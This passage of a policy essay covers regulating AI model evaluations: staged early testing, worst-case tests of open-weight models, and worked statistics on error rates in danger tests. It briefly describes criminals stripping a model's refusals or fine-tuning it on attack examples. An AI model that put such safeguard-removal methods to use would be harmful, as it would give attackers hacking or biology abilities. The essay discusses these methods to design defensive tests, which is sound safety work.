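A company can't finish evaluating a model before anyone uses it, because testers have to use it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says companies should complete the risk assessment in the October 2026 practices before training runs, tests and deployments. They can therefore start evaluating a model before anyone uses it, by relying on forecasts and results from earlier models.

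R7 adds a stage between this assessment and the full evaluation. A few testers would first use the coding assistant in a contained environment and run quick tests of its hacking and biology abilities. If the results were no worse than the previous assistant's, other employees could start using it under normal monitoring. If they were much worse, the company would restrict access while it investigated. The full evaluation, including any long trials, would only have to be finished before release.

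Opponents could say that this slows research, since a company may produce many versions of a model in a week. Retesting each version would be excessive. The company could instead screen versions at intervals, or when it gives a new one to many more people, and accept that it may miss a sudden jump in ability between tests.

### Open-weight models

A test of an open-weight model has to account for what people will do to the model after release. A criminal can remove a coding assistant's refusals, train it further on examples of successful attacks, or connect it to better tools.

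Before releasing its open-weight models in 2025, OpenAI tried to deal with this by testing a worst case. It trained the models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured the results. It used the findings in deciding to publish the weights. R6 calls for the same kind of test.

Such a study gives only an estimate. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most criminals, so its modified models may be more dangerous than anything they could produce soon. But people will have years to work on the weights, using methods nobody knew at the time of the test. A developer should therefore leave a wider margin of safety than it would for a hosted model.

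Schuett and colleagues wanted NIST to treat developers of open models differently, and SIIA opposed a single approach for all of them. SIIA described a range of access, from a hosted service, through services that let customers fine-tune a model, to published weights. The test should depend on where a model falls in that range. For instance, if customers can fine-tune the hosted coding assistant, the company should check whether fine-tuning removes its refusals, even though the weights stay private.

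SIIA also argued, citing a government report, that open models should not face much stricter limits than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. R6 is compatible with this. It requires a harder test because users can do more with an open model, but the result may be no worse. If a modified version of the assistant is no better at hacking than models anyone can already download, releasing the assistant adds little danger.

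### What can an unreliable test justify?

Even a well-designed test will make mistakes, and a rule has to specify what happens after a bad result. Suppose developers want to release 40 models, four of which are dangerous. A test catches three of the four and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 36, or 3.6 models on average.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
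| Not flagged | 1 | 32.4 | 33.4 |
| Total | 4 | 36 | 40 |

Of the 6.6 flagged models, only three are dangerous, or about 45 per cent. One dangerous model gets through.

The test is still worth running. Before the test, any given model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Afterwards, the chance is about 45 per cent for a flagged model and 3 per cent for the rest, so officials know which models to examine more closely. That is a good reason to make developers run the test and report the result.

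An automatic bar on release would stop 3.6 harmless models along with three dangerous ones. On these figures, the bar is worthwhile if stopping a dangerous model does more than 1.2 times as much good as stopping a harmless one does damage (3.6 ÷ 3). To stop a model that could help start a pandemic, it would be worth stopping far more than 1.2 harmless ones.

Nobody knows the real figures. If the test wrongly flagged 30 per cent of harmless models instead of 10 per cent, it would flag 10.8 of them, and only about 22 per cent of flagged models would be dangerous. Regulators can learn the error rates only by collecting results and comparing them with what happens later, which is another reason to start with a duty to report.

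Automatically barring the coding assistant from the market after a bad result would also give its developer a strong reason to test it with weak prompts, few tools and a short deadline. A duty to report would reduce that incentive but not remove it, because a bad result can still bring unwelcome attention. An automatic bar also rules out less restrictive remedies, such as limiting the assistant to verified security firms. And it does nothing about a dangerous model that passes, which customers might trust more because it has official clearance.

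Officials could instead order a second test of the flagged models. If that test had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would flag 2.25 of the three dangerous models and 0.36 of the 3.6 harmless ones. About 86 per cent of the models flagged twice would be dangerous, which is a much better basis for stopping a release. But the second test would clear 0.75 dangerous models that the first had caught. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, because two tests of the same model tend to share weaknesses.

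A temporary hold until the second test is finished is therefore easier to defend than a permanent bar after the first. The case for a hold is strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody could withdraw them if the second test confirmed the danger.
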